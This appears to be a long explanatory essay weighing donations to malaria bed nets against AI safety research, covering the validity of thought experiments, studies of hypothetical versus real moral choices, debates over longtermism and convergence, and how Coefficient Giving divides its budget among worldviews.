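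Neither philosopher needs to deny that torture would be right in the case as described. They worry that someone will draw a rule from the case and officials will apply it without the certainty that made the case persuasive. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz, for example, proposed that judges should be able to issue warrants for torture. Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, describes how, once opponents of torture admit that some number of lives would justify it, the debate turns to how serious the consequences have to be. Since a terrorist attack could be enormous, the answer tends to favour torture.

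The donor's case can lead someone to reason the same way. A person who agrees that a known 1-in-4-billion reduction in extinction risk is worth more than one child's life has accepted that some reduction is large enough. Attention then turns to the number of lives at stake, and with 10¹⁶ lives, almost any guess about the research's effect will favor it over saving the child. By then nobody is asking whether the reduction is known, although the person agreed on the assumption that it was.

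The two cases also differ in ways that make the donor's less dangerous. A ban on torture protects people best when officials treat it as absolute, so even a justified exception does harm by weakening it. Funding research doesn't weaken any comparable rule. If the donor guesses wrong about the research, the child whom the nets would have saved dies. That loss is grave but limited, and the donor can choose differently next year.

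The unrealistic assumptions in the donor's case also favour different choices. Assuming that the child will certainly be saved favours the nets, while assuming that the effect of the research is known favours the research. Removing all the assumptions therefore does not automatically bring us back to the nets. In the ticking bomb case, the assumptions all favour torture, so removing them brings most people back to opposing it.

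### Internal and external validity

In a 2016 paper on thought experiments, the philosopher James Wilson borrows a distinction from the social sciences that helps identify which assumptions do harm. A drug trial has internal validity if the drug, and not some other difference between the groups, caused the patients to recover. It has external validity if the drug would also work for patients outside the trial. A trial that excludes everyone over 60, for instance, can have internal validity but lack external validity.

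A thought experiment has internal validity, roughly, if readers respond to the feature its author wanted to test. It has external validity if their judgement also holds in other situations, including real ones. Wilson thinks external validity is an especially hard problem in ethics, because a consideration that decides a simple case may count for less, or count differently, once the missing details are added.

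*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) accepts that imaginary cases can have both kinds of problem, but denies that this is a decisive objection to using them. We should judge each case by its role in an argument. A case that refutes a universal principle needs little external validity, since one counterexample is enough, while a case meant to guide donors needs a great deal.

The donor's case makes five assumptions, and they do not all fare equally well.

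The limited budget is the safest assumption. Readers understand it easily, and it is true of every donor, because nobody can spend the same dollar twice. The objection to the ticking bomb case does not apply to it.

Restricting the donor to two options improves internal validity by ruling out a compromise. A real donor can split the gift, but if $2,500 does half as much good as $5,000 in either cause, splitting achieves less than giving everything to the better one. That condition roughly holds for small gifts, but not for a foundation large enough to fund all the best projects in a field. A real donor might also know of a third charity that is better than both, so a ranking of nets and research does not show that either deserves the money.

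The certain rescue has a problem with internal validity because readers picture a particular child, while nets save statistical lives. We can test whether this affects a reader's answer by describing the same gift as 830 nets, each of which slightly lowers one child's risk of death. If a reader chose the rescued child over the research but doesn't choose the nets over it, they were responding to the child being identified rather than to the difference between high and low probabilities.

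Assuming that the rescue is certain does little to limit what the thought experiment can teach about real choices. GiveWell bases its averages on trials and on records of who receives the nets, and the errors for individual gifts even out when many people give. The police in Luban's example have no such average to rely on.

The known effect of the research is the weakest assumption on both counts. Someone told that it lowers the risk of extinction by exactly 1 in 4 billion may accept the premise but still doubt that anyone could know this. If they choose to save the child, we cannot tell whether they object to small probabilities or don't believe the figure. A lottery would separate these two explanations. Suppose $5,000 buys one of four billion tickets in a fair draw, and the winning ticket prevents the deaths of all 8 billion people alive. Like the research, the ticket saves two people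 in expectation, but nobody has to trust a guess about its effect. Someone who still prefers to save the child objects to acting on such a small chance, or to adding up small benefits. If they would buy the ticket but not fund the research, they distrust the estimate.

A real donor has no such figure, and the guesses used earlier fall both above and below the break-even reduction in risk for people alive today. The thought experiment therefore assumes what a donor who counts only present people most needs to find out. Shue and Luban find the same fault in the ticking bomb case.

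Leaving out side effects is an abstraction in Shue's sense. The torture case leaves out the institution that supplies the torturers. Here the omissions include the possibility that safety research helps a developer build more dangerous systems, and whatever the surviving children go on to do. If these indirect effects outweigh the direct ones, as Bostrom suggests they might, a donor learns very little from a verdict about the direct benefits.

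Karnofsky's utilitarian sets such effects aside because nobody knows whether helping people today would raise or lower the risk of extinction. That is reasonable when we have no evidence either way, but less so when there is a particular reason to expect harm, as there may be with a grant to a company racing to build the AI systems in question.

### How strange may a case be?

A separate complaint is that some examples are too far removed from life for our reactions to mean anything. In 2011 the philosopher Jakob Elster considered two objections to such examples, which can involve ray guns and creatures that don't exist. One is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. The other is that our intuitions developed for ordinary situations and may not work in bizarre ones. He takes both objections seriously but does not think they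 rule out outlandish cases altogether.

An artificial case counts against a principle only if the principle is meant to cover it. "Give to charities that have been tested in trials" is advice for people in our circumstances, so its failure in a universe full of positronium computers is no objection to it. Fanaticism makes a claim about every probability above zero, however small, so anyone who asserts it must accept strange cases like Dyson's Wager as fair tests, even though the wager is a poor guide to giving.

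The donor's case is less outlandish than Dyson's Wager, since malaria, bed nets, AI systems and research groups all exist and nothing in it breaks a law of nature. But few people have any feeling for the difference between a chance of 1 in 8 billion and 1 in 8 trillion, although it determines whether the research saves one life in expectation or a thousandth of one. Elster's second worry therefore applies here too. It applies much less to Kowalczyk's case of the volcano and its two islands, which uses five people and a chance of one in three. A writer who wants to rely on readers' intuitions has good reason to begin with a case like that and argue from it to the larger one, as Kowalczyk does.

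### Do people do what they say they would?

Karnofsky's defence assumes that people can find out what they value by imagining a choice. Psychologists have tested something close to this with a variant of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, replaced the people with mice. Participants first answered traditional hypothetical dilemmas. Later they stood in front of two cages and were told that a machine was about to give five mice a painful electric shock. If they pressed a button, one mouse in the other cage would get the shock instead. The shock was fake, but they didn't know that. Other participants only read about the mice and said what they would do.

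About a third of the people who imagined the choice would have left the five mice to be shocked, but only about one in six of those who faced it did so. The experiment had 208 participants, according to a conference abstract by Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018). People were more willing to sacrifice one mouse to spare five when the choice was real, which may be surprising, since one might expect them to hesitate with a live animal in front of them.

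People's answers to the traditional dilemmas did not predict whether they would press the button, but they predicted how people thought and felt about the decision. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, participants who preferred to reason about outcomes were more likely to say they would press it in the hypothetical version, and felt less doubt and discomfort about doing so. That preference was not associated with what people did in the laboratory. Bostyn still regards research on hypothetical judgements as crucial, but thinks a field that studies nothing else may miss important influences on behaviour.

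The study could easily have missed a modest correlation, so the lack of one shouldn't be given too much weight. Each person made one real choice between two options, and about five in six chose the same one, which left little variation for any questionnaire to explain. This does not account for the difference between the two groups, which is the firmer result.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) make the more basic criticism that Bostyn and colleagues wanted to know whether moral judgements predict behaviour, but never asked participants for a moral judgement about the mice. Participants who said "I would press the button" were predicting their own behaviour, and a person can make that prediction while thinking that pressing the button is wrong. In an earlier experiment, Gold, Pulford and Colman had recorded both moral judgements and decisions. Participants watched an animation and could change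 which children in Uganda would lose a real meal. Their judgements depended on how the harm came about, but their decisions did not. So even properly measured moral judgements can differ from what people do.

A later study used people instead of mice. Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an account by one of the researchers, describes how hundreds of participants answered hypothetical dilemmas, including one about a general who must decide whether to authorise a bombing. For the real dilemma, participants could walk up to a person, look them in the eye and press a button to say that this person should receive the pain. The design deals with the complaint that mice are not people, but it is still a poor model of giving to charity, because a donor chooses between distant strangers and does not harm one of them to help the rest.

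Studies with money come closer. Economists often ask people what they would pay for something, such as the protection of a forest, and compare that with what similar people pay when the money is real. When James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 such studies in 2005, the median hypothetical figure was about a third higher than the actual one, and in some studies the gap was far larger. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people money and let them give it up to reduce the electric shocks another person received. People kept much more of it when the money and the shocks were real than when both were imagined.

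People therefore seem to overstate their generosity, which is a reason to distrust surveys about how much they would give. Their ranking of two charities may be more reliable. The donor in the thought experiment cannot keep the $5,000, so exaggerated generosity need not favour either cause. But these experiments are weak evidence about how donors would treat a chance of 1 in 8 billion. None of them offered people real money to divide between a likely rescue and a tiny chance of a huge one, and the mouse experiment involved no uncertain outcomes.

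Better experiments of this kind could help a charity forecast its income or a researcher explain why people give as they do. They could not show that fanaticism is true or that aggregation is false. Even if every participant had left the five mice to be shocked, that would not settle whether they should have pressed the button.

How people act can bear indirectly on a principle by giving us a reason to trust one judgement less. Someone might say that the research is better but buy nets every year. They may lack willpower, disbelieve the figures, or never have valued the research as much as they said. In the last case, the thought experiment has not served the purpose Karnofsky gives it, and an argument that rests on that person's reported intuition loses some support.

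Many arguments about tiny probabilities rest on more than a single reaction. The chain of trades, for instance, exposes a conflict between beliefs that remains however people behave in a laboratory. A donor who discovers that they would refuse the last gamble in real life still has to decide whether to reject one of the trades or transitivity.

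## Why do critics say the choice is rarely faced?

Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, gives reasons to think it is largely true that nobody has to choose between bed nets and AI research, so people who say this aren't always avoiding a hard question. Alexander writes a widely read blog and supports work on AI risk, and his post is about how to explain that work to the public. He thinks advocates put people off by starting with what we owe descendants in the year 30,000, when they could say that AI might soon kill the listener and everyone the listener knows.

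Alexander defends a version of the convergence claim, which says that people who care about those alive now and people who care about all future generations should, in practice, spend money on the same things. He allows some exceptions, such as a longtermist who pays to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, because the gain would compound over many centuries, or to gradually improve society's values. But he rarely sees longtermists do either except for the sake of nearer benefits. Most of them expect AI to end or transform civilisation within the next hundred years, so they plan for the same period as a thoughtful person who cares only about that century.

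### Alexander's two examples

To show where the two kinds of concern would part, Alexander imagines a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. He supposes that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. For someone who counts only people alive at the time, ending the poverty is worth

1 billion people × 1/10 = 100 million lives,

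and the chance of preventing the war is worth

10 billion people × 1/100 = 100 million lives.

That person should be indifferent. A longtermist also counts everyone who would never be born. If there would be 10¹⁴ future people, the 1% chance is worth another trillion lives, 10,000 times as much as ending the poverty.

Alexander then admits that he contrived the example. There is almost never an option to lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, and he calls it a "hack" he needed to make the two people disagree. The option had to be that large because, on either view, a 1% chance of saving everyone is worth far more than any ordinary project. Preventing 100 million deaths at $5,000 each would cost $500 billion, even if health charities could find that many people to save at that price.

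Alexander's second example uses a smaller chance of saving everyone. With about 7 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of averting apocalypse would save 7,000 lives in expectation, and he estimates that health charities could save as many for $30 million. If spending $30 million on existential risk lowered the danger by exactly one in a million, someone who counts only present people would again be indifferent between the two, while a longtermist would strongly prefer the work on risk. Alexander doubts that anyone is in this position. He says that nobody can reliably calculate so small a change, and that a person with $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more.

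Even if he is right that the two moral views agree, donors still have to choose between charities. Suppose a longtermist and a donor who cares only about the present both conclude that AI research is the better use of $5,000. They no longer need to argue about future generations, but each still has to decide not to buy nets.

People who call the choice unreal tend to mix up four arguments: that the danger is close enough to threaten people alive today, that its reduction is too small to calculate, that donors can give to both causes, and that the money for one would never have gone to the other. These arguments support different conclusions, so they need separate answers.

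### A danger within our lifetimes

Alexander cites a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated a 10% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such a system might kill everyone, most people have a reason to care even without a theory about the distant future.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) makes the same point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* He imagines someone studying bed nets who discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to cause human extinction within a few decades. They would need to convince people that the parasite existed, but nobody would ask them for a philosophical argument about why extinction mattered. Yglesias thinks AI is similar. That it may soon kill us is a very controversial factual claim, but adding that we should try to prevent this makes it no more controversial.

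That is a good reason to think someone can support AI safety without being a longtermist, but it doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of the next dollar. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland tested the argument and concluded that putting existential risk ahead of other causes may depend on caring about future people after all. A comment on the post suggests one reason. The first $1 billion spent on existential risk may do a lot of good, but the world will probably spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and by then an extra donation might achieve 10 to 100 times less.

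A fall in returns of that size matters if only present people count. The most optimistic guess earlier was that research saves a present life for $125. If returns are ten times lower, the cost is $1,250, still less than with nets. If they are a hundred times lower, it is $12,500, and the donor should buy nets.

The argument from nearness also works only if the danger is large. One writer who replied to Alexander points out that if the risk from AI over the next 30 years were 1 in 1,000, a longtermist would still consider it one of the most important problems, whereas someone who discounts the future would be much less sure. The same writer calls the usual arguments for a high probability brittle. The two views should therefore agree more often for readers who put the danger at 5% or 10%, like the median respondents in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, than for readers who side with Thorstad.

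### Effects too small to calculate

Alexander is right that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of apocalypse. A donor with $5,000 has one six-thousandth of the $30 million in his example, and would presumably change the risk far less. But donors who can't calculate the effect of a gift still have to decide who gets the money, so they face the choice just as often, even though it is harder to make.

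His other claim, that $30 million would probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million, is compatible with this one, since we can know that a suitcase weighs more than a gram without owning scales that measure grams. But we need good reason to think that the true effect is well above the one-in-a-million threshold, and the guesses in this field don't provide it. On the most hopeful of the earlier guesses, $30 million lowers the risk by 30 in a million. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, it lowers the risk by only 0.3 in a million, in which case someone who counts only present people should give the money to a health charity instead.

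The case Alexander dismisses is therefore within the range of reasonable guesses. Another reply to his post says that paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction does not seem totally implausible to someone pessimistic about changing the world. Such a person might hesitate if only present people count, but would have a very strong reason to pay if future people count too. So for a pessimist, the philosophical disagreement does affect where the money goes.

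### Giving to both

Alexander thinks that people who worry about existential risk are usually acting like a "moral parliament" when they give to other causes. They treat their moral convictions as parties with seats and let each party spend some of the budget. This is a sensible response to doubt about morality, because someone who is fairly confident, but not certain, that future people matter may not want that belief to decide where every dollar goes.

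Splitting a gift avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but the donor still has to allocate the parliament's seats by deciding how much each conviction should count. A donor who gives 80% to AI safety and 20% to nets has made that decision, and the dollars that pay for research don't pay for nets.

Yglesias goes further and calls prioritising "a little bit fake". He and his colleagues give a tenth of their newsletter's subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund, and he writes an occasional column about AI. He says he does almost everything he can about AI risk, but that this is very little, because after a few columns on the subject he would only bore people. He gives money to health and uses some of his influence on AI, and he doesn't feel that doing one leaves him less able to do the other.

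This describes his own position well, and probably that of many people whose time is useful in one place and money in another. But it depends on how quickly the value of his columns falls. A research group with no money for salaries could still use a second donation, so the tenth of his revenue that goes to health could have paid for AI research instead. His example shows that a person can help both causes without much sacrifice, but he still had a choice about where to give the money.

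### Money from different pockets

Yglesias also cites figures showing that, up to 2022, new money for catastrophic risks within effective altruism had added to the money for global health rather than replacing it. He says he has never seen anyone claim to be $75 million short of carrying out a plan with a high probability of averting extinction, and that anyone with such a plan could find the money. He thinks it more worthwhile to compare either cause with what rich people usually fund. Stephen Schwarzman, for example, gave Yale $150 million to renovate a building as a cultural centre, enough to save 30,000 people at $5,000 a life.

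The best reason to think the choice is rare is that the nets and the research have separate budgets, so they don't compete for the same dollar. But total health funding can rise even if some donors have moved their money to AI. Requiring a plan with a high probability of success is also too strict, because research may be worth funding even if it has a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, and it may well lack $75 million.

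Greaves and Tarsney (2023) make the point more systematically in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observing that most decisions do not include the option of funding AI safety. If a transport minister tried to give the money for a city's buses to AI researchers, higher authorities or the courts would stop it. Someone choosing between cereal and toast for breakfast does not have the option of choosing a nuclear arms treaty instead. The standard argument for longtermism applies most clearly to philanthropists who can support any cause, talented people choosing a career, and some policymakers.

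Greaves and Tarsney consider whether people might face the choice in ordinary decisions without realising it. Suppose a woman has promised to give half of whatever is left in her bank account each month to an organisation that works to prevent engineered pandemics. Every purchase she makes slightly reduces how much it receives. If the future is large enough, that small effect might matter more than whether she enjoys her breakfast. They find this kind of argument suggestive but inconclusive, because most people don't give to such organisations and the indirect effects may be extremely weak.

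### What governments should pay for anyway

Governments have the largest separate budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which agencies already use to decide whether a safer road is worth building.

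They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates of the risk over the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. At that rate, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

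They then propose a package of measures, including new vaccines, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. The lowest value that the Department of Transportation places on saving a life is $7 million, so the benefit is

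181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.

Agencies give less weight to benefits that come later. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, still well above the cost. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions conservative and think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate.

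In a 2025 online discussion, the *Existential Choices Symposium*, some participants argued that the government's value for a life is meant for choosing between small safety projects and is little guide to what a country would pay to avoid extinction. They noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. They are right to warn against treating the figure as exact, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its precise value. On the conservative assumptions, the package would still pass if a life were worth $4.4 million. The 0.1 percentage points are harder to defend, because Shulman and Thornley support them only with the judgement that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours.

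Most of the money would also go to pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. By the paper's method, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction, but showing that the whole package is worth its cost doesn't show that the AI spending would achieve it.

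The package can pass the government's test and still save fewer lives per dollar than bed nets. If it reduces the risk of 5 billion deaths worldwide by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million people in expectation, at a cost of $80,000 per life. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. A donor who wanted to save as many present lives as possible could still do better with nets, at $5,000 per life. The package passes because the United States is willing to pay millions of dollars to save one American, and Congress is not deciding whether to spend that money on children in Nigeria instead.

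Shulman and Thornley's argument gives taxpayers a reason to fund protection against catastrophe even if they aren't longtermists, but it gives a private donor no reason to stop buying bed nets. If governments followed their recommendations, the donor might have even less reason to switch, because the best AI safety projects would already be funded.

### How far does the agreement go?

Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first. The best projects would be justified under either policy, they argue, and further spending would achieve much less. One reason is that each project leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease begins to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories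 would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

A longtermist can accept all of this and still want to pay for the second measure, and for many less effective ones. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2022), an essay that replies to Alexander and Yglesias, argues that strong longtermism makes much less effective projects worth funding. If there will be 10²⁴ future people, a project needs to lower existential risk by only 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ for every $100 to match GiveWell's best charities. At that rate, it would be worth spending the whole annual output of the United States to lower the risk by 5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent. The essay takes this as a reason to reject strong longtermism, but anyone who accepts the view will approve of projects that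 nobody else would consider.

Greaves and Tarsney ask how much the world would have to spend on existential risk before spending more was no longer justified. They try a simple model with logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of an extra dollar halves whenever total spending doubles. They suppose the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its income. If an extra dollar spent on it does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal amount is less than 1% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal amount is about 71%, which leaves roughly $3,570 per person each year for everything else. Greaves and Tarsney say some longtermists put this ratio at 10 or less, and others at 10,000 or more.

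In the same model, two donors who agree now could come to disagree. Someone who counts 10¹⁴ future people values preventing extinction about 12,500 times as much as someone who counts only the 8 billion alive today. Both may prefer AI safety to nets while little money goes to AI safety. As spending on it grows, the donor who counts only present people will eventually switch to nets, while the longtermist will keep preferring research until spending is about 12,500 times higher. If the first donor switched when the world was spending $10 billion a year, the two would disagree until it was spending $125 trillion a year, which is more than the world economy produces.

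Greaves and Tarsney say the evidence for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive, and they doubt that the result would be as grim as it sounds. They imagine a society in which most people work on preventing catastrophes and eat only rice and beans. Such a society probably couldn't last, because people would burn out or rebel. They think it somewhat more likely that, once the obvious projects had enough money, the best ways to reduce the risk would be good government, education and prosperity, which also help people alive now. They also believe that raising health systems everywhere to the minimum international standard would save more lives per dollar than bed nets, even counting only its effect on extinction from pandemics. In these cases, a donor who cared about both present and future people might not have to give up much.

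### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill doesn't think that caring about present people and caring about future people lead to the same priorities, even now. In his reply to Alexander's post, he adds that any agreement between the two would be "very fragile". It could end if the evidence changes or, as the logarithmic model illustrates, as more money goes to reducing existential risk.

He worries mainly about winning support for a policy but not for the reasons behind it. If we persuade people to eat less meat for their health, they may replace beef with chicken, which could make things worse for animals because a chicken provides so much less meat than a cow. Similarly, people who back AI safety only because they fear for their own lives might learn how much good AI could do for them, decide that the danger is small by comparison, and push for faster development. If AI progress slowed and the danger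 seemed more distant, they might move on to something else. They would also have little reason to care whether a safe AI system was used to make bad values permanent.

Alexander could reply that the agreement holds for now, even if it is fragile. A donor deciding where to give this year needs to know what is true this year, and can change the decision later. MacAskill's point has more force for people building institutions or movements meant to last for decades. It also counts more against Alexander's advice about how to talk to the public than against his claim that the hard choice rarely comes up.

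### Is the agreement suspicious?

Another doubt is about how people come to believe that one cause is best by two standards. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines a man called Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is best for that too. We suspect that he likes opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

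Lewis's argument is partly statistical. If two standards were unrelated and there were 100 options, the best option by one standard would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best by the other. Most standards people care about are related, and things that help the world's poor tend to help the future too. Even so, the best option by one standard usually isn't the best by the other. People who train to be the fastest runner, for example, stop doing what would make them the best thrower. And among the many options that are very good but not the best by the first standard, one will probably happen to do exceptionally well by the second.

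Lewis aimed this mainly at people who accept that the far future matters most and then conclude that the poverty or animal charity they already supported is also the best way to improve it. He found no good examples among supporters of far-future causes, but suspected that his own bias might be the reason. A reply to Alexander applies the argument in the other direction. It would be strange if someone began to care about all future generations, an enormous group of people, and none of their priorities changed.

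In the case of AI, the overlap has an innocent explanation. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future people from existing, so any work that makes it less likely helps both groups. Oliver has no comparable link between opera and human welfare. This explains why reducing the risk is good by both standards, but it gives no reason to expect the same project to be the best by both, let alone to help people alive today more than bed nets do. Lewis thinks the best option by one standard is likely to be only pretty good by another. A donor focused on people alive today could therefore accept that AI safety is pretty good and still give the money to a malaria charity.

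### Work that does little for people now

The convergence claim is weakest for projects whose benefits nearly all come later. Shulman and Thornley call these "pure longtermist goods". Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save hardly any of the people alive now. But to a longtermist, the survival of a few thousand people could make the difference between extinction and a long recovery, a difference Parfit thought most people underrate.

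Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually, which they think would pay for extensive refuges. They also say longtermists should not push governments to go further, even in private, partly out of respect for other citizens and partly because people might stop trusting longtermists who did. This is a plausible political compromise, but it would not be needed if the two views recommended the same spending.

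There may be many such projects. Greaves and Tarsney consider investing money for philanthropists to use centuries from now, and encouraging people to settle space sooner. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that longtermists should work on more than preventing catastrophe. Over the next hundred years, people may make permanent decisions about who holds power, what rights digital minds have, and who owns the resources of other planets. Better decisions could improve the whole future without changing the chance of extinction.

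In one of the paper's cases, caring about the long term counts against reducing the risk. Terrorists have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will kill everyone with them this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but it would be more authoritarian and less open to new ideas, and would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. A longtermist should reject it, because it gives up 5% of the future's value to avoid a 1% chance of losing everything. With 8 billion people alive, the government would save 80 million of them in expectation, so someone who cared only about present people might well support it.

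Our influence on such decisions may not last. In the 2025 symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas an improvement in society's values could easily fade unless something fixes it in place. MacAskill answered that such a fixed outcome is quite a bit more likely this century than total extinction, but Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. If Mogensen is right, the best longtermist projects are mostly those that also protect people alive now, and Alexander's claim is much more plausible.

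### What rarity would show

If the critics are right and only a few thousand people will ever have to choose between a malaria charity and AI research, everyone else could manage without an answer, but those few thousand would still need one. The rarity of the choice would not help them find it. Similarly, a hospital seldom has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, but when that happens, the doctors still have to decide who gets the ventilator.

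Alexander's invented choice between poverty and war illustrates the same point. Whether the two options are equally good depends on whether future people count, even if nobody can end the poverty of a billion people. Some of the few who do face such a choice control a great deal of money. A foundation that decides where to send $1 billion moves as much as 200,000 donors with $5,000 each.

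## Which funders have to choose, and how do they do it?

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving set aside $1 billion for health programmes in poor countries. Later that year it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety by December. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It can spend that money on either cause, so unlike most donors and governments, it has to choose between them.

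Coefficient Giving's interest in AI began with reasoning much like that of the donor in the thought experiment. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls the argument of ten years ago as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger worked on global health and doubted at first that AI deserved so much attention. He writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he half expected AI progress to slow down in each of the last few years, and that it never did.

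The amounts have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives yearly figures for AI and for preventing dangerous pandemics. The 2025 figure for health comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and includes grants for farm animals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
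| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| Global health and wellbeing | no matching figure | over $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations alone |

These numbers come from separate announcements and aren't fully consistent. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but the three entries for that year already exceed $2.1 billion. Some figures may count money promised and others money paid out. We also can't tell from these figures how the balance between health and AI has changed, because the 2025 health figure includes money for farm animals and 2024 has no matching figure.

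Coefficient Giving funds both causes from the same budget. Its largest grant ever was its $212 million share of a $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell provided the rest. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. At $5,000 a life, that $160 million could have saved 32,000 people.

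### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews instead of ranking all its possible grants on one scale. Its *Worldview Diversification* sets out this approach. A worldview is a set of assumptions about what matters morally, how change happens and what kind of evidence to trust. Four worldviews guide its grants. Grants under the global health worldview aim for measurable gains in wellbeing, often among the world's poorest people. Those under the catastrophic risk worldview aim to prevent unlikely disasters that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. The other two worldviews prioritize scientific progress and animal suffering.

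Suppose a foundation has $100 million and takes only the health and catastrophic risk worldviews seriously. It first judges health to be 60% plausible and catastrophic risk 40%.

In this example, it then divides the money in proportion to how plausible it finds each worldview, so health gets $60 million and catastrophic risk gets $40 million. A real foundation need not follow those proportions so exactly. Open Philanthropy explained in 2016 that its approach meant putting significant resources behind several worldviews, not dividing them evenly, and Coefficient Giving still doesn't claim to use a precise formula.

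Next, the funder spends each worldview's share according to that worldview. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* suggests imagining that each share belongs to a different person with different values. The person with the health money buys nets and saves 12,000 lives at $5,000 each. The person with the catastrophic risk money looks for the most promising work on AI and doesn't have to show that the work does more good than nets.

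Finally, the two can make deals. In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed giving more money to worldviews that have outstanding opportunities by their own standards. Suppose AI researchers have an unusually good opportunity this year, while nets will do about as much good next year as they do now. The person with the health money could lend $20 million this year in return for $25 million next year, and both would expect to achieve more than without the deal.

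### What a single scale would recommend

Within health, Coefficient Giving does use a single scale. Its unit is the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), each dollar it spends on health must now do at least 1,000 times that much good, down from about 2,000 times. Saving a year of healthy life for $100 meets the new standard.

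GiveWell measures good per dollar in a different unit, but Coefficient Giving's new minimum of 1,000 converts to roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, below GiveWell's own minimum of 6. GiveWell was therefore turning down programmes that did more good per dollar than some that Coefficient Giving would fund. Moving money to GiveWell until the two minimums match should save more lives for the same total spending, and Coefficient Giving describes this as its most important reason for choosing GiveWell.

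A foundation could try to do the same with health and AI. Suppose it is unsure whether future people count as much as present people or not at all, expects there to be 10¹⁴ of them, and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for what research achieves. Spending $1 million on nets saves 200 lives. Spending it on research saves 80 present people in expectation, or about a million people if future people count. The last column shows how much of a $100 million budget would go to research if the foundation instead divided its money in proportion to how plausible it finds each view.

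| Probability that future people count | Expected lives per $1 million of research | Where a single scale sends the whole budget | Research's share if divided by plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | nets | nothing |
| 0.01% | 180 | nets | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,080 | research | $100,000 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | research | $1 million |
| 40% | about 400,000 | research | $40 million |

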